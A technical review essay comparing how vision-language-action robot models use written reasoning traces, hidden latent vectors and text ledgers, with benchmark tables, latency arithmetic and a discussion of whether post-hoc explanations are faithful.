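When Zawalski and colleagues reported their 28-point gain, they couldn't tell how much of it came from writing the trace at run time and how much from training on it. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two, and considered three explanations for the gain. Learning to write about objects and plans might improve the model's representations. The text might act as an intermediate step that makes the link from image to action easier to learn. Or the extra tokens might just give the model more computation.

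They designed a training recipe to test each explanation. Reasoning pre-training first teaches the model to write only traces, then trains the same weights to output only actions. Reasoning dropout uses the normal sequence of trace and action but removes the trace from some examples, so the model learns to act with or without it. Co-training mixes trace-only examples with action-only examples. Scaffolding shows the model the trace during training but doesn't teach it to write one. With any of the four recipes, the trained robot can go straight from image to action.

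The last recipe controls for computation by replacing the trace with 100, 200 or 300 blank "thinking tokens", which lengthen the sequence without adding content.

The LIBERO-90 column in the table shows each policy's average over 13,500 simulated episodes. A third used normal scenes, a third used shifted objects, and a third also had distracting objects. The last column covers 111 trials per policy on a real arm, with the same kinds of task that Zawalski and colleagues used.

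| Training | Writes a trace when acting | LIBERO-90 | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3% | – |
| Co-training | No | 69.3% | – |
| No reasoning data | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| 100 thinking tokens | Blank tokens | 63.9% | – |

Blank tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The control is imperfect because a model that writes a trace feeds each word back in before choosing the next, which blank tokens can't reproduce. Chen and colleagues also ran this control only on a small model with 1 billion parameters.

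The results fit the first explanation best. Both recipes that did well without generating text at run time train the model to write traces. Scaffolding differs from dropout only in omitting that training, and it achieved about a third of dropout's gain.

Co-training also teaches the model to write out reasoning, but it barely helped. Chen and colleagues suspect that a co-trained model learns to write and to act with largely separate parameters, and that it learns a worse way to map images to actions before its representations of objects and plans are good. With pre-training, all the parameters have already adapted to reasoning when the model starts learning to act.

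In simulation, dropout did as well as the full trace, and turning its text back on at run time did not help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to LIBERO-90 being narrow, with only 90 tasks. The plan and object names hardly vary within a task, so the model can probably memorise them.

On the real arm, the policy that generated the full trace still did best, with a success rate 27 points higher than the policy trained without reasoning data. Pre-training on reasoning gave 19 of those points without generating any trace at run time. Most of the gain may therefore come from training, which partly answers the question Zawalski and colleagues left open. The policies that generated no trace also ran about three times as fast as an optimised version of the full-trace policy.

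The paper's percentages for individual tasks imply that the full trace succeeded in 86 trials and pre-training in 77. Two groups of tasks account for the whole difference. When the robot had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the full trace succeeded in 6 of 9 trials and pre-training in none. When the target was high up, the full trace succeeded in 7 of 12 trials and pre-training in 4. In the other 90 trials, each policy succeeded 73 times.

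These numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible. Chen and colleagues compared the dropout policy with the full one and found that the robot tended to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle when it acted without writing out its reasoning. A trace that puts a box around the wrench, or states that the arm must move up because the pot is on a platform, addresses those mistakes.

They recommend using the full trace when success matters more than speed, dropout when the tasks are narrow, and pre-training when they are varied. Pre-training takes more training steps, but its reasoning data doesn't need to be paired with robot actions. Dropout lets an operator switch the text back on, but the action then depends on the text, so the operator would be inspecting a policy that may behave differently from the one that runs without it.

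### Hiding the trace from the action expert

Chen and colleagues changed both the mix of training examples and the use of text, so it is hard to attribute a difference to either. Lu and colleagues kept the training data the same and changed one connection inside the model.

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes a sequence of positions. Each position draws information from others through a mechanism called attention, and a mask specifies which positions it may draw on. In training, the sequence contains the context $c$ (the camera images, the instruction and any record of earlier steps), then the reasoning text $r$, and finally the positions where the action expert produces the movement $a$. In the explicit version, the action expert can draw on both the context and the text:

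$$\pi(a \mid c, r)$$

In TacitVLA, the mask hides the text from it:

$$\pi(a \mid c)$$

Both versions learn from the same combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ measures errors in the movement, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures errors in the tokens that the main model writes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

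Training on the text can still improve the action, because both depend on the same internal representation of the image. Suppose the model is trained to write that the stove knob is on the right. The positions that produce those words must get the knob's location from the positions that represent the image, so training pushes the image positions to encode it. The action expert draws on the same image positions, so it can use the location without access to the sentence.

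Lu and colleagues also point out that the explicit version gets no extra information when the robot runs. It writes its trace from the same images and instruction that TacitVLA receives, so the trace can add only computation.

The test used LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks across 10,030 cases. A third policy with the same architecture was trained without any reasoning text.

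| LIBERO-Plus | No reasoning | Explicit trace | Masked trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Robot starts in a different position | 59.7% | 71.1% | 69.9% |
| Camera in a different place | 41.0% | 51.5% | 42.2% |
| Changes to the sensor | 51.7% | 51.1% | 60.0% |

On average, the masked policy kept nearly all of the gain at less than a third of the latency. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough. But the average includes two large differences that cancel out. The explicit policy was nine points better than the masked one with a moved camera, where the masked policy barely improved on the policy without reasoning, and nine points worse with sensor changes.

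A written trace may help the robot when the view is unfamiliar because it describes where objects are. Zawalski and colleagues also found a larger gain with an unfamiliar camera position than with the familiar one. It is harder to explain why an explicit trace would lose its advantage under sensor changes. The error margins in these tests come from repeated evaluations of the same trained policies, so they don't include chance differences between training runs. Those differences might explain part of both gaps.

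In simulated driving, the overall scores were again close:

| Driving | No reasoning | Explicit trace | Masked trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Drives with an at-fault collision | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Drives with any collision | 16.1% | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Distance per at-fault collision or road departure | 0.87 km | 1.01 km | 0.87 km |

Each policy had 1,323 drives, so the explicit policy caused about 73 collisions, the masked policy 89 and the policy without reasoning 91. Lu and colleagues write that both reasoning policies caused fewer at-fault collisions, but the masked policy improved on the policy without reasoning by only two or three drives, well within the variation between runs. The explicit policy's advantage over the masked one is larger, but still only 16 drives. The test also favours the explicit policy because the simulated traffic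 evidently waits for its slower decisions.

*ZR-0*, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, uses the same principle on a larger scale. *Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) describes training it on about 1,000 hours of robot data, nearly all with reasoning labels. Its action expert draws only on the prompt, so the robot can skip the reasoning trace and produce an action chunk in about 100 ms. It succeeded in 97.8% of trials on the standard LIBERO tasks. That score is weak evidence for the method, since the policy that Lu and colleagues trained without any reasoning reached 98.5%. They also note that the work on ZR-0 includes no comparison with a version that writes its reasoning.

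It is also unclear which kinds of text make the best training targets. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that the field lacks a principled understanding of this and calls for a systematic study of larger reasoning datasets. A trace could contain bounding boxes, plans and explanations of movements, some of which may improve the representation much more than others.

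### When the text is the robot's memory

In some tasks, the robot can't discard the text because it needs it later. A robot asked to press a button three times has to keep track of how many presses it has made, because the button looks the same after each one. *Where Memory Belongs* (2026) includes the number of completed repetitions among the facts that a robot can't recover from its current observation.

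For these tasks, Lu and colleagues gave their reasoning policies a running list of subtasks. Each time the model is called, it writes the next subtask, and the software adds it to the list, which later calls receive as input. In the Press Button task, two numbers lie on the table. The left number is how many times the robot has to press the left button, and the right number is how many times it has to press the middle button. It then has to press a third button to confirm.

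| Policy | Success on Press Button |
|---|---|
| No reasoning and no ledger | 7.7% |
| Ledger entry written before the action | 73.3% |
| Ledger entry written after the action | 74.3% |

The large gap mostly shows the value of having a record. On three other tasks in the same set, all three policies scored within a point of one another. The two ledger policies are nearly equal on Press Button, so the robot needs the entry for its later actions but not for the one it is about to take.

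The model can therefore write the entry while the arm is moving. Let $T_{\text{action}}$ be the time to produce the action, $T_{\text{reason}}$ the time to write the entry, and $T_{\text{exec}}$ the time the arm needs to carry out the movement. The delay is

$$T_{\text{action}} + \max(0,\; T_{\text{reason}} - T_{\text{exec}})$$

In another set of counting tasks, the three times were 127, 93 and 800 ms:

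$$127 + \max(0,\; 93 - 800) = 127 \text{ ms}$$

The explicit version takes 220 ms. The time the method saves depends on how long the movement lasts. If the movement lasted only 50 ms, the model would still be writing when the next call was due, and the delay would be 127 + 43 = 170 ms.

The same formula gives the delay when the agent explains every action on tasks that don't need a memory. On LIBERO, writing the trace takes about 345 ms and the arm moves for 250 ms, so the delay would rise from 147 to about 242 ms, half that of the explicit version. In driving, it would rise from 127 to about 170 ms. Lu and colleagues mention explaining every action in safety-critical systems but leave it to future work.

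The counting results also depend on $\lambda$, the weight that training gives to the text. As $\lambda$ varied, the masked policy's success on the counting tasks ranged from 82.5% to 89.5%, and the explicit policy's from 73.0% to 86.7%. Lu and colleagues report each policy at its best setting, where the masked one led by 2.8 points. That lead is smaller than the effect of changing $\lambda$, so it doesn't show that writing the text afterwards is better.

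### What the record says about the world

A ledger shows an investigator information that the robot uses, but its entries record what the robot set out to do and not whether it succeeded. If the gripper misses a button, the line about pressing it stays in the list.

In Press Button, the final ledger had the right count in 99.7% of episodes, but the robot completed the task in 74.3%. According to Lu and colleagues, whenever the masked policy failed, its ledger was correct and the number of physical presses was wrong. In about a quarter of all episodes, someone reading the ledger would have wrongly believed that the robot had pressed the buttons as asked.

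The system in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs. A planning model rewrites a text summary after each new observation and picks the next subtask, and a separate VLA turns the subtask into actions, 30 at a time. The summary is meant to cover failures as well as progress, so people can inspect both. Its accuracy depends on whether the planner detects from the camera image that the press didn't register.

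Text is also compact, which helps with long tasks. *MEM* (2026) stores the last few moments as video and older events as short text, and can keep track of a task for tens of minutes. A robot that has just failed to grasp a cup needs to see how the cup slipped, but ten minutes later it only needs to know that the cup is in the dishwasher.

However, a robot's memory doesn't have to be readable. *MOST* (2026) describes a policy that stores the past in learned vectors. Training shapes these vectors to capture the robot's progress and the state of objects, and the policy uses them directly to produce actions. This avoids writing text, but an investigator can't read the memory to find out how often the robot pressed the button.

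### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues keep the text in the model's output but reverse the order. In the usual order, which they call think-then-act, the model writes the reasoning $r$ first and bases the decision $d$ on it, along with the image $v$ and the instruction $p$:

$$p(r, d \mid v, p) = p(r \mid v, p)\; p(d \mid r, v, p)$$

In decide-then-explain, the decision comes first and the reasoning depends on it:

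$$p(d, r \mid v, p) = p(d \mid v, p)\; p(r \mid d, v, p)$$

The two products describe the same pair of outputs, but the model learns different things from them. In think-then-act training, the model receives the correct trace before it predicts the decision. In the underground car park, that trace usually ends by stating which way to turn, so the model can learn to copy the turn from the trace instead of working it out from the image. In decide-then-explain training, it has to work out the turn from the signs and arrows in the image. The text still influences training, because the model then has to describe those signs and arrows in its explanation.

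The reversed order gave the best results on all three tasks:

| Training and output | Navigation F1 | Average path error | LIBERO-90 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 73.49% | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Think-then-act | 72.14% | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
| Decide-then-explain | 74.50% | 1.80 m | 69.2% |

The navigation result is the strongest. The gain of 2.36 points over think-then-act is about 118 more correct turns in 5,000 test scenes. The path error hardly changed.

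The manipulation result is less certain. LIBERO-90 involved 900 trials per policy, so 2.1 points amount to 19 trials, about the size of the standard error. Lin and colleagues also discarded failures in which the robot never moved, which favours whichever policy froze more often. The figure for the policy without a trace comes from an earlier publication, so other differences in the set-up may have contributed to its lower score.

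### Was it the training or the order?

A model trained to think first differs from one trained to decide first even before the robot starts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their comparison as proof that the order at run time causes the difference in results. They announce a test in which a model trained to think first must decide first, but their tables don't include a result for it.

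They do report a model trained on both orders in equal parts. With the same weights, its F1 was 71.71% when it wrote the trace first and 74.04% when it decided first. That gap is almost as large as the one between the two separately trained models, so the order at run time matters, at least for this model. For the path task, deciding first reduced the error from 1.87 to 1.83 metres.

There is also some evidence from models that weren't trained in either order. Lin and colleagues asked two general models questions about videos, changing only whether the prompt requested the answer or the reasoning first. Answering first scored one to four points higher in all six comparisons. However, the test did not involve robots acting on the answers.

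Lin and colleagues also argue that deciding first makes the model rely more on what it perceives. When they replaced the image with a black frame, the correct turn became about 3.6 times less likely in decide-then-explain and only 1.3 times less likely in think-then-act, assuming natural logarithms. But a trace written from the original image mentions the exit sign. If that trace stayed in place when the image went black, the model could still get the sign's direction from the text, so the smaller drop in think-then-act wouldn't mean its decision depended less on the scene.

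All these tasks are short. The driving model makes one decision from the current view, and the robot arm works for at most 400 steps. Lin and colleagues leave long-horizon planning as an open question. Their method doesn't keep the explanation for later, so it won't help with a task like Press Button unless someone adds a ledger.

### Stronger models gained less from a trace

The same study suggests that the benefit of thinking first depends on how good the model already is. Lin and colleagues took one model at three stages of its general training and trained each version on the navigation task, with and without traces.

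| Earlier training | F1 without a trace | F1 with a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic matching of images and text | 63.73% | 68.89% |
| Also general driving data | 70.40% | 69.13% |
| Also traffic signs and parking markers | 73.49% | 72.14% |

The weakest version gained about five points from the trace, while the others lost more than one. On the path task, the weakest version also improved clearly, while the other two had slightly larger errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that text helps a model that can't yet extract what it needs from the image, but hinders one that can.

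That may be right, but three stages of one model are little evidence for a general rule. The stages also differ in driving knowledge, so the pattern may depend more on that than on overall ability. Text quality also matters, since the strongest version did improve with the shorter, better-organised traces.

Lin and colleagues write that the pattern also appears in robotic manipulation, but their only manipulation experiment used a single model, and a trace before the action raised its success by five points. In the real-arm trials by Chen and colleagues, the full trace also beat every silent policy. The evidence that thinking first harms capable models comes from Li Auto's private driving data, which other researchers can't easily check.

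### What a later explanation is worth

Foutter and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which a reader can assess from the trace and the action, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the action to come about through the trace. An explanation written after an action can't have caused it, so it can't be mechanistically faithful. In the ledger tasks, the text can influence the next action, but not the one it accompanies.

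In decide-then-explain, the model has access to the chosen action when it writes the explanation. TacitVLA instead generates the explanation from the observation and any ledger, without access to the movement that the action expert produced, so the two designs lead to different errors.

Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane and there is room on both sides. TacitVLA's action expert starts from random noise, so it might steer left on one attempt and right on another. The text could therefore describe a move to the left while the car goes right. A monitoring system could compare the text with the car's movement and raise an alarm when they disagree.

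With decide-then-explain, such a disagreement is much less likely, because the model has already decided to turn right and can write a reason to fit. If the exit sign points left, the explanation may omit it or describe it wrongly. An investigator would then find a consistent account of a bad decision. Lin and colleagues recommend these later explanations for safety audits but didn't test their accuracy.

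A later explanation may still be useful. The text and the action depend on the same representation of the scene, so a model that calls a hammer a screwdriver in its explanation may well have confused them when it moved the arm. How far this holds depends on how much the two tasks share. If the suspicion about co-training is correct, and a model can learn to write and to act with largely separate parameters, its explanation could be accurate but omit the reason the action went wrong.

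Researchers have begun to test explanations of this kind on models that answer questions. In one condition of *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the model answers a question about an image and must then explain the answer, mentioning only the objects that mattered. This makes the explanation specific enough to check: if it mentions an exit sign, someone can remove the sign from the image and ask the question again.

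*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a broader standard: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar situations. The test has three steps:

1. An observer receives the model's input and its answer, either with or without the explanation.
2. The observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly different input.
3. If the explanation is faithful, observers who received it should predict more accurately.

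The paper reports that language models' explanations of themselves help with such predictions. The test doesn't require the text to have caused the answer, so it would suit both decide-then-explain and TacitVLA. For example, if a car turned right and cited the exit sign, the observer could predict what it would have done had the sign pointed left. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such a test.

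An explanation finished after the arm starts moving can also be useful. In the counting tasks, the masked policy's ledger entry is ready about 220 ms after the observation, which is when the explicit policy's arm would start to move. By then, the masked policy's arm has been moving for 93 ms and has about 700 ms of the movement left. Software that recognised a wrong subtask in the text could still stop the arm, but not in time to prevent harm from the first tenth of a second of movement.

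## Moving the reasoning into hidden states

TacitVLA and decide-then-explain let the model act sooner by making the action independent of the text. In another approach, called latent reasoning, the model still reasons before acting, but it keeps its intermediate steps as vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network, instead of writing them out in words. It then bases the action on those vectors.

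### From words to vectors

When a language model writes a trace, each pass through the network ends with a vector of several thousand numbers. The model uses this vector to pick a token, which it feeds into the next pass. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published for language models in 2024, skips the token and feeds the vector itself into the next pass as a "continuous thought".

A few vectors can in principle replace a long trace, because picking a token discards most of what the vector contained. Llama 2 chooses each token from 32,000 options, so a token carries at most 15 bits. Each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 65,000 bits at two bytes each. No model uses all of that capacity, but a small part of it would hold the coordinates of a bounding box, which take a dozen or so tokens to write. A vector can also keep two possibilities open until the model acts.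 When a model reasoning in text can't tell a hammer from a screwdriver, it has to write one word or the other, and the rest of its text builds on that choice.

Each vector still takes a full pass through the model if it depends on the one before. With fixed work $F$, a time $\tau$ per pass and $M$ vectors, the action is ready after

$$F + M\tau$$

Llama 2 takes 9.6 ms per pass on an H100. At that speed, computing six vectors one after another adds 58 ms, compared with 1.65 seconds for a trace of 172 tokens. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DualCoT-VLA* that Coconut and the robot models that followed it still compute their vectors in sequence. Their model computes all 20 of its vectors in one pass, together with the image and the instruction. This removes nearly all of $M\tau$, and the vectors add 4.4 ms.

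The parallel method has less computational depth than the sequential one, in which the second vector can build on the finished result of the first. In a single pass, all the vectors move through the layers together, so each can draw only on unfinished versions of the others. That is probably enough to find a cup and work out which way to move, but may not be enough for a long chain of deductions.

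Latent reasoning is also harder to train. A written trace provides a correct next word at every position, but nobody knows the correct value of a hidden vector. Without another training signal, the vectors can collapse, becoming nearly identical and carrying almost no information. The robot models below differ mainly in the signal they use.

### Replacing a trace piece by piece

Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, start with written reasoning and gradually remove it. Their 4-billion-parameter model, LaRA-VLA, trains on traces that contain the current subtask, a box around the target object, and the current motion. These traces are much shorter than those of Zawalski and colleagues, which put boxes around every object in the scene.

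The table follows one training example, in which the robot puts a potato in a bowl. The last column gives the number of training steps for the LIBERO version.

| Stage | Subtask | Box | Motion | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Carry the potato toward the bowl" | Four coordinates | "The robot is closing the gripper" | 5,000 |
| 2, first part | Vector | Four coordinates | "The robot is closing the gripper" | 2,000 |
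| 2, second part | Vector | Vector | "The robot is closing the gripper" | 2,000 |
| 2, third part | Vector | Vector | Vector | 2,000 |
| 3 | Vector | Vector | Vector | 40,000 |

In every stage, the model also predicts what the camera will see next. It doesn't draw a picture but predicts the vectors that its own image encoder would produce for the next frame. The loss in the first stage is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

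$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cot}}$ measures errors in the text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$ is the distance between the predicted and actual image vectors, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ measures errors in the action tokens. By the end of the second stage no text remains, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

The three vectors now have no correct text to match. They keep their content only because the image and action predictions that follow depend on them. If the subtask vector stopped encoding where the potato should go, both predictions would get worse. In the third stage, an action expert replaces the action tokens and learns by flow matching to produce the movement from the hidden vectors.

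LaRA-VLA takes 135 ms per call on an A100, a data-centre processor one generation older than the H100. Bai and colleagues compare this with 4,434 ms for a 7-billion-parameter embodied chain-of-thought model. Part of the difference must come from LaRA-VLA's smaller size and its action expert, and they give no time for a version of LaRA-VLA that writes out its reasoning.

The model succeeded in 97.9% of trials on LIBERO. The more informative test is on SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real robot data, where they trained versions of the model with different kinds of reasoning. Each version had 96 trials, so the percentages convert to these counts:

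| Reasoning | Successes out of 96 |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Written text | 56 |
| Hidden vectors in place of text | 62 |
| Predicted image vectors | 61 |
| Both kinds of vector | 66 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning helps substantially more than written reasoning. But the two text-based versions differ by only six trials, and each result has a standard error of about five trials. The 66 successes may also be a favourable result, because another test that averaged six snapshots of the model from later in training gave 64.2%, or about 62 successes.

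They also tested the full model without its hidden vectors at run time, and it succeeded 59 times. So about half of the gain over the version without reasoning came from training alone, which fits what Chen and colleagues found with written traces. The effect of using the vectors varied by task. They raised success with a spoon from 14 to 23 out of 24, but lowered it with a carrot from 21 to 15.

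On a real robot, LaRA-VLA completed 27 of 48 long tasks, while GR00T N1.5, a VLA that doesn't reason first, completed 23. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Compressing a long trace into six vectors

In *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model writes long traces, and a student model with 3 billion parameters learns to do the same reasoning in six hidden vectors, which it computes one after another.

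1. The teacher writes five traces for the same scene. A reward scores each one, partly by how well the planned path matches a demonstration, and the method keeps the best trace $\tau^+$ and the worst $\tau^-$.
2. The student produces its six vectors, $z$.
3. A small language model called the verbalizer estimates how probable each of the two traces is, given $z$. The student's loss falls when its vectors favour the better trace.
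4. The student also learns to match the teacher's internal representation of the planned path, and to predict five points along that path.

The preference loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verb}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(\tau^+ \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^- \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability without the vectors, $\beta$ is 0.1, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the vectors raise the log-probability of the good trace by 10 and that of the bad one by 4. The difference is 6, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 6)$, or 0.44. If the vectors raised both by the same amount, the loss would be 0.69. Encoding content that good and bad traces share, such as a description of the table, therefore doesn't reduce the student's loss.

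This loss doesn't ensure that the vectors encode where the arm should go, so the method needs the fourth step. The teacher writes its path as 60 to 70 tokens of coordinates. The student instead has five extra positions in its input, and each outputs one point in the same pass. A separate action model then learns to turn the internal representation of the path into movement, while the student's weights stay fixed.

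Fast-ThinkAct takes 805 ms per decision, compared with 5,674 ms for ThinkAct, an earlier model of the same size that writes about 250 reasoning tokens. The advertised 89.3% reduction in latency is relative to a larger version of ThinkAct, which takes 7,513 ms.

Most of the remaining 805 ms is probably not spent on reasoning. ThinkAct makes roughly 315 sequential passes for its reasoning and path, and Fast-ThinkAct makes six. If the two models do the same fixed work, the 4,869 ms difference between them comes to about 16 ms per extra pass. Fast-ThinkAct's six passes would then take about 95 ms, and removing them would still leave a delay of about 710 ms.

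On LIBERO, Fast-ThinkAct succeeded in 89.7% of trials and ThinkAct in 83.1%. Huang and colleagues also report results that show where this gain came from:

| Policy | LIBERO success |
|---|---|
| Basic training, no reasoning examples | 86.9% |
| Teacher, which writes its reasoning | 88.5% |
| Student without the preference loss | 88.6% |
| Student without preference loss or path matching | 86.3% |
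| Full student | 89.7% |

The teacher already did 5.4 points better than ThinkAct, so replacing text with vectors accounts for at most 1.2 points of the 6.6-point gain. More importantly, the student did no worse than its teacher, even though it used six vectors instead of a long trace. Performance fell when Huang and colleagues tried 30 or 100 vectors, which they attribute to redundant or noisy information.

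### Computing every step in one pass

DualCoT-VLA, the parallel model, adds 20 positions to its input. Sixteen learn to represent the geometry of the scene, and the other four learn to represent the plan. During training, a projector uses the sixteen geometry vectors to reconstruct what Depth Anything 3, a model that estimates distances from images, computes for the same picture. A small language model with fixed weights receives only the four plan vectors and has to write out the full annotated trace. Neither the projector nor the small language model runs when the robot acts.

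The losses combine as

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{lin}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lin}}$ is the language model's error in reproducing the trace. LaRA-VLA drops the text loss once vectors have replaced the text. DualCoT-VLA keeps it throughout, and Zhong and colleagues argue that this prevents collapse.

They timed three versions with the same main model and action expert on one H100:

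| Version | Main model | Action expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 53.7 ms | 22.5 ms | 76.2 ms |
| Written reasoning | 3,156.0 ms | 27.5 ms | 3,178.5 ms |
| Parallel vectors | 58.1 ms | 25.1 ms | 83.2 ms |

This is the cleanest timing comparison in this section, because the versions differ only in how they reason. The vectors take far less time than a written trace, but Zhong and colleagues give no success rate for the version that writes text, so their results don't show whether the vectors work as well.

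Success on LIBERO was 96.5% without reasoning and 98.8% with it. About two thirds of the gain came from the long tasks, where success rose from 92.0% to 98.2%, or 31 more successes in 500 trials. The plan vectors alone raised success on the long tasks to 96.0%, and the geometry vectors alone raised it to 95.0%.

Some of this gain may not require the vectors at run time. TacitVLA got most of its improvement by training on text that the action expert never used, and LaRA-VLA kept about half of its gain without its vectors. Removing the 20 positions after training would show how much DualCoT-VLA depends on them.

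### Stopping early

AVA-VLA, the system in *Think Less, Act Early*, computes its hidden steps in sequence but doesn't always take all of them. It keeps a single hidden state $z$ and revises it up to five times:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \Delta z_k$$

A small network uses the current state and the camera image to choose each revision $\Delta z_k$. After each revision, a gate estimates whether the state is good enough to act on, and the robot acts if the gate's score exceeds 0.55. The gate's training labels come from checking whether three more revisions would have made a noticeable difference.

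The signal for training the hidden steps is the robot's success, not text. Reinforcement learning treats each revision as a decision and gives it the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,H - 0.1\,\lVert z_{k+1} - z_k \rVert^2$$

$r_{\text{task}}$ reflects success at the task, $H$ measures how random the choice of revision is, and the last term penalises large jumps. This training took about 1.2 million steps in the simulator.

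| Gate threshold | Average revisions | Latency | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 108 ms | 96.1% |
| 0.55 | 2.3 | 145 ms | 98.3% |
| Never stops early | 5.0 | 312 ms | 98.0% |

The gate usually stops within two revisions when the arm only has to reach for something, and allows more for difficult manipulation. When it stops too soon, the arm tends to hover near the target or make small corrections.

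How much time this saves is unclear, because the paper gives two latencies for five revisions, 312 ms in the table and 156 ms in a test of fixed depths. With the second figure, the saving is only 7%. DualCoT-VLA would gain almost nothing from such a gate, since all of its vectors together take less than 5 ms.

### The matched-latency test

The test in *Think Less, Act Early* that cut written reasoning short also included AVA-VLA, with about the same time per call:

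| Policy | Latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 92 ms | 91.2% |
| Written reasoning, cut short | 143 ms | 78.8% |
| Hidden steps | 144 ms | 98.3% |

AVA-VLA scored nearly 20 points higher than the text model, but it had learned to finish within its budget and the text model hadn't. The test therefore doesn't show that reasoning in hidden states beats a short text trace from a model trained to be brief.

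The policy without reasoning is also a weak baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, AVA-VLA scores 95.8% without its hidden steps, and OpenVLA-OFT, the model it builds on, scores 97.1%. The advantage falls from 7.1 points to 2.5 against the first of these and 1.2 against the second.

Reinforcement learning may explain much of the remaining difference. In the matched test, the policy without reasoning was trained only by imitating demonstrations. When the model with hidden steps was also trained only by imitation, it scored 96.6%, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT. In a harder set of tests, with changes to lighting, friction and other conditions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 80.2%, AVA-VLA without reinforcement learning 83.2%, and the full AVA-VLA 89.3%. So the hidden steps may help a little by themselves, but two thirds of the gain over OpenVLA-OFT in the harder tests appeared only with reinforcement learning.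 A fair comparison would give the text model the same training and let it learn to use its 143 ms.

Huang and colleagues came closer to such a comparison, though they tested questions about videos and scenes, not robot control. Their teacher averaged 49.8 points with its full trace and 46.3 when they cut the trace to six tokens, which was no better than writing nothing. A version trained to write only about 50 tokens scored 47.8, and the student with six hidden vectors scored about 53, roughly five points higher. But the student also learned to choose between good and bad traces and to match the teacher's path, so the two models differed in more than the form of their reasoning.

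### A benchmark near its ceiling

LaRA-VLA, DualCoT-VLA and AVA-VLA score between 97.9% and 98.8% on LIBERO. TacitVLA's counterpart without reasoning reached 98.5%, so these scores can't show which method reasons best or whether the tasks require reasoning.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) uses LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the standard tasks but succeeded in at most 2.5% of trials when the task changed. It had apparently learned to repeat movements from training, largely regardless of the instruction.

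The model produces several hidden vectors in sequence, which the action expert uses for the whole action chunk. Its success rate averaged 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$. The largest gains came when objects had moved (from 26.8% to 39.3%) and when the task had changed (from 24.8% to 37.1%). A robot has to work out a new movement in these cases, so the gains are better evidence for latent reasoning than another percentage point on standard LIBERO would be.

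A second copy of the model has to predict the correct action from the same vectors, so training penalizes vectors that only the first copy can use. This is a mild test because the second copy's weights are a running average of the first's. A model with a different training history might not be able to use the vectors.

### Visual evidence in place of text

Much of the text in embodied chain-of-thought describes things the camera shows, such as the position of a cup. *VisualThink-VLA* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is built around an unmodified OpenVLA, supplies that information as vectors from separate image-processing tools.

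The design began with six kinds of evidence: object locations, edges, recent motion, spatial relations, depth, and the outlines of object regions. Depth and outlines rarely helped and took extra time, so they were dropped. At each step, a small network called a router chooses which of the other four the policy needs. When the arm is approaching a mushroom, for example, the router might select the mushroom's location and recent motion. Another small network turns the selected evidence into a few vectors and inserts them before OpenVLA generates its action.

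To train the router, Gao and colleagues first built a version that always uses all four kinds. The selective version learns to reproduce that version's action probabilities as well as the demonstrated actions. It also learns from labels that mark which evidence matters in each scene. The selection is strictly on or off when the robot runs, but training with strict choices proved unstable, so they blended them with the router's probabilities:

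$$\bar{m} = 0.65\,m_{\text{hard}} + 0.35\,m_{\text{soft}}$$

If the router gives motion a probability of 0.4 and leaves it out, $m_{\text{hard}}$ is 0 and $m_{\text{soft}}$ is 0.4. The policy still receives the motion evidence at a weight of 0.14, so training can detect whether that evidence would have been useful.

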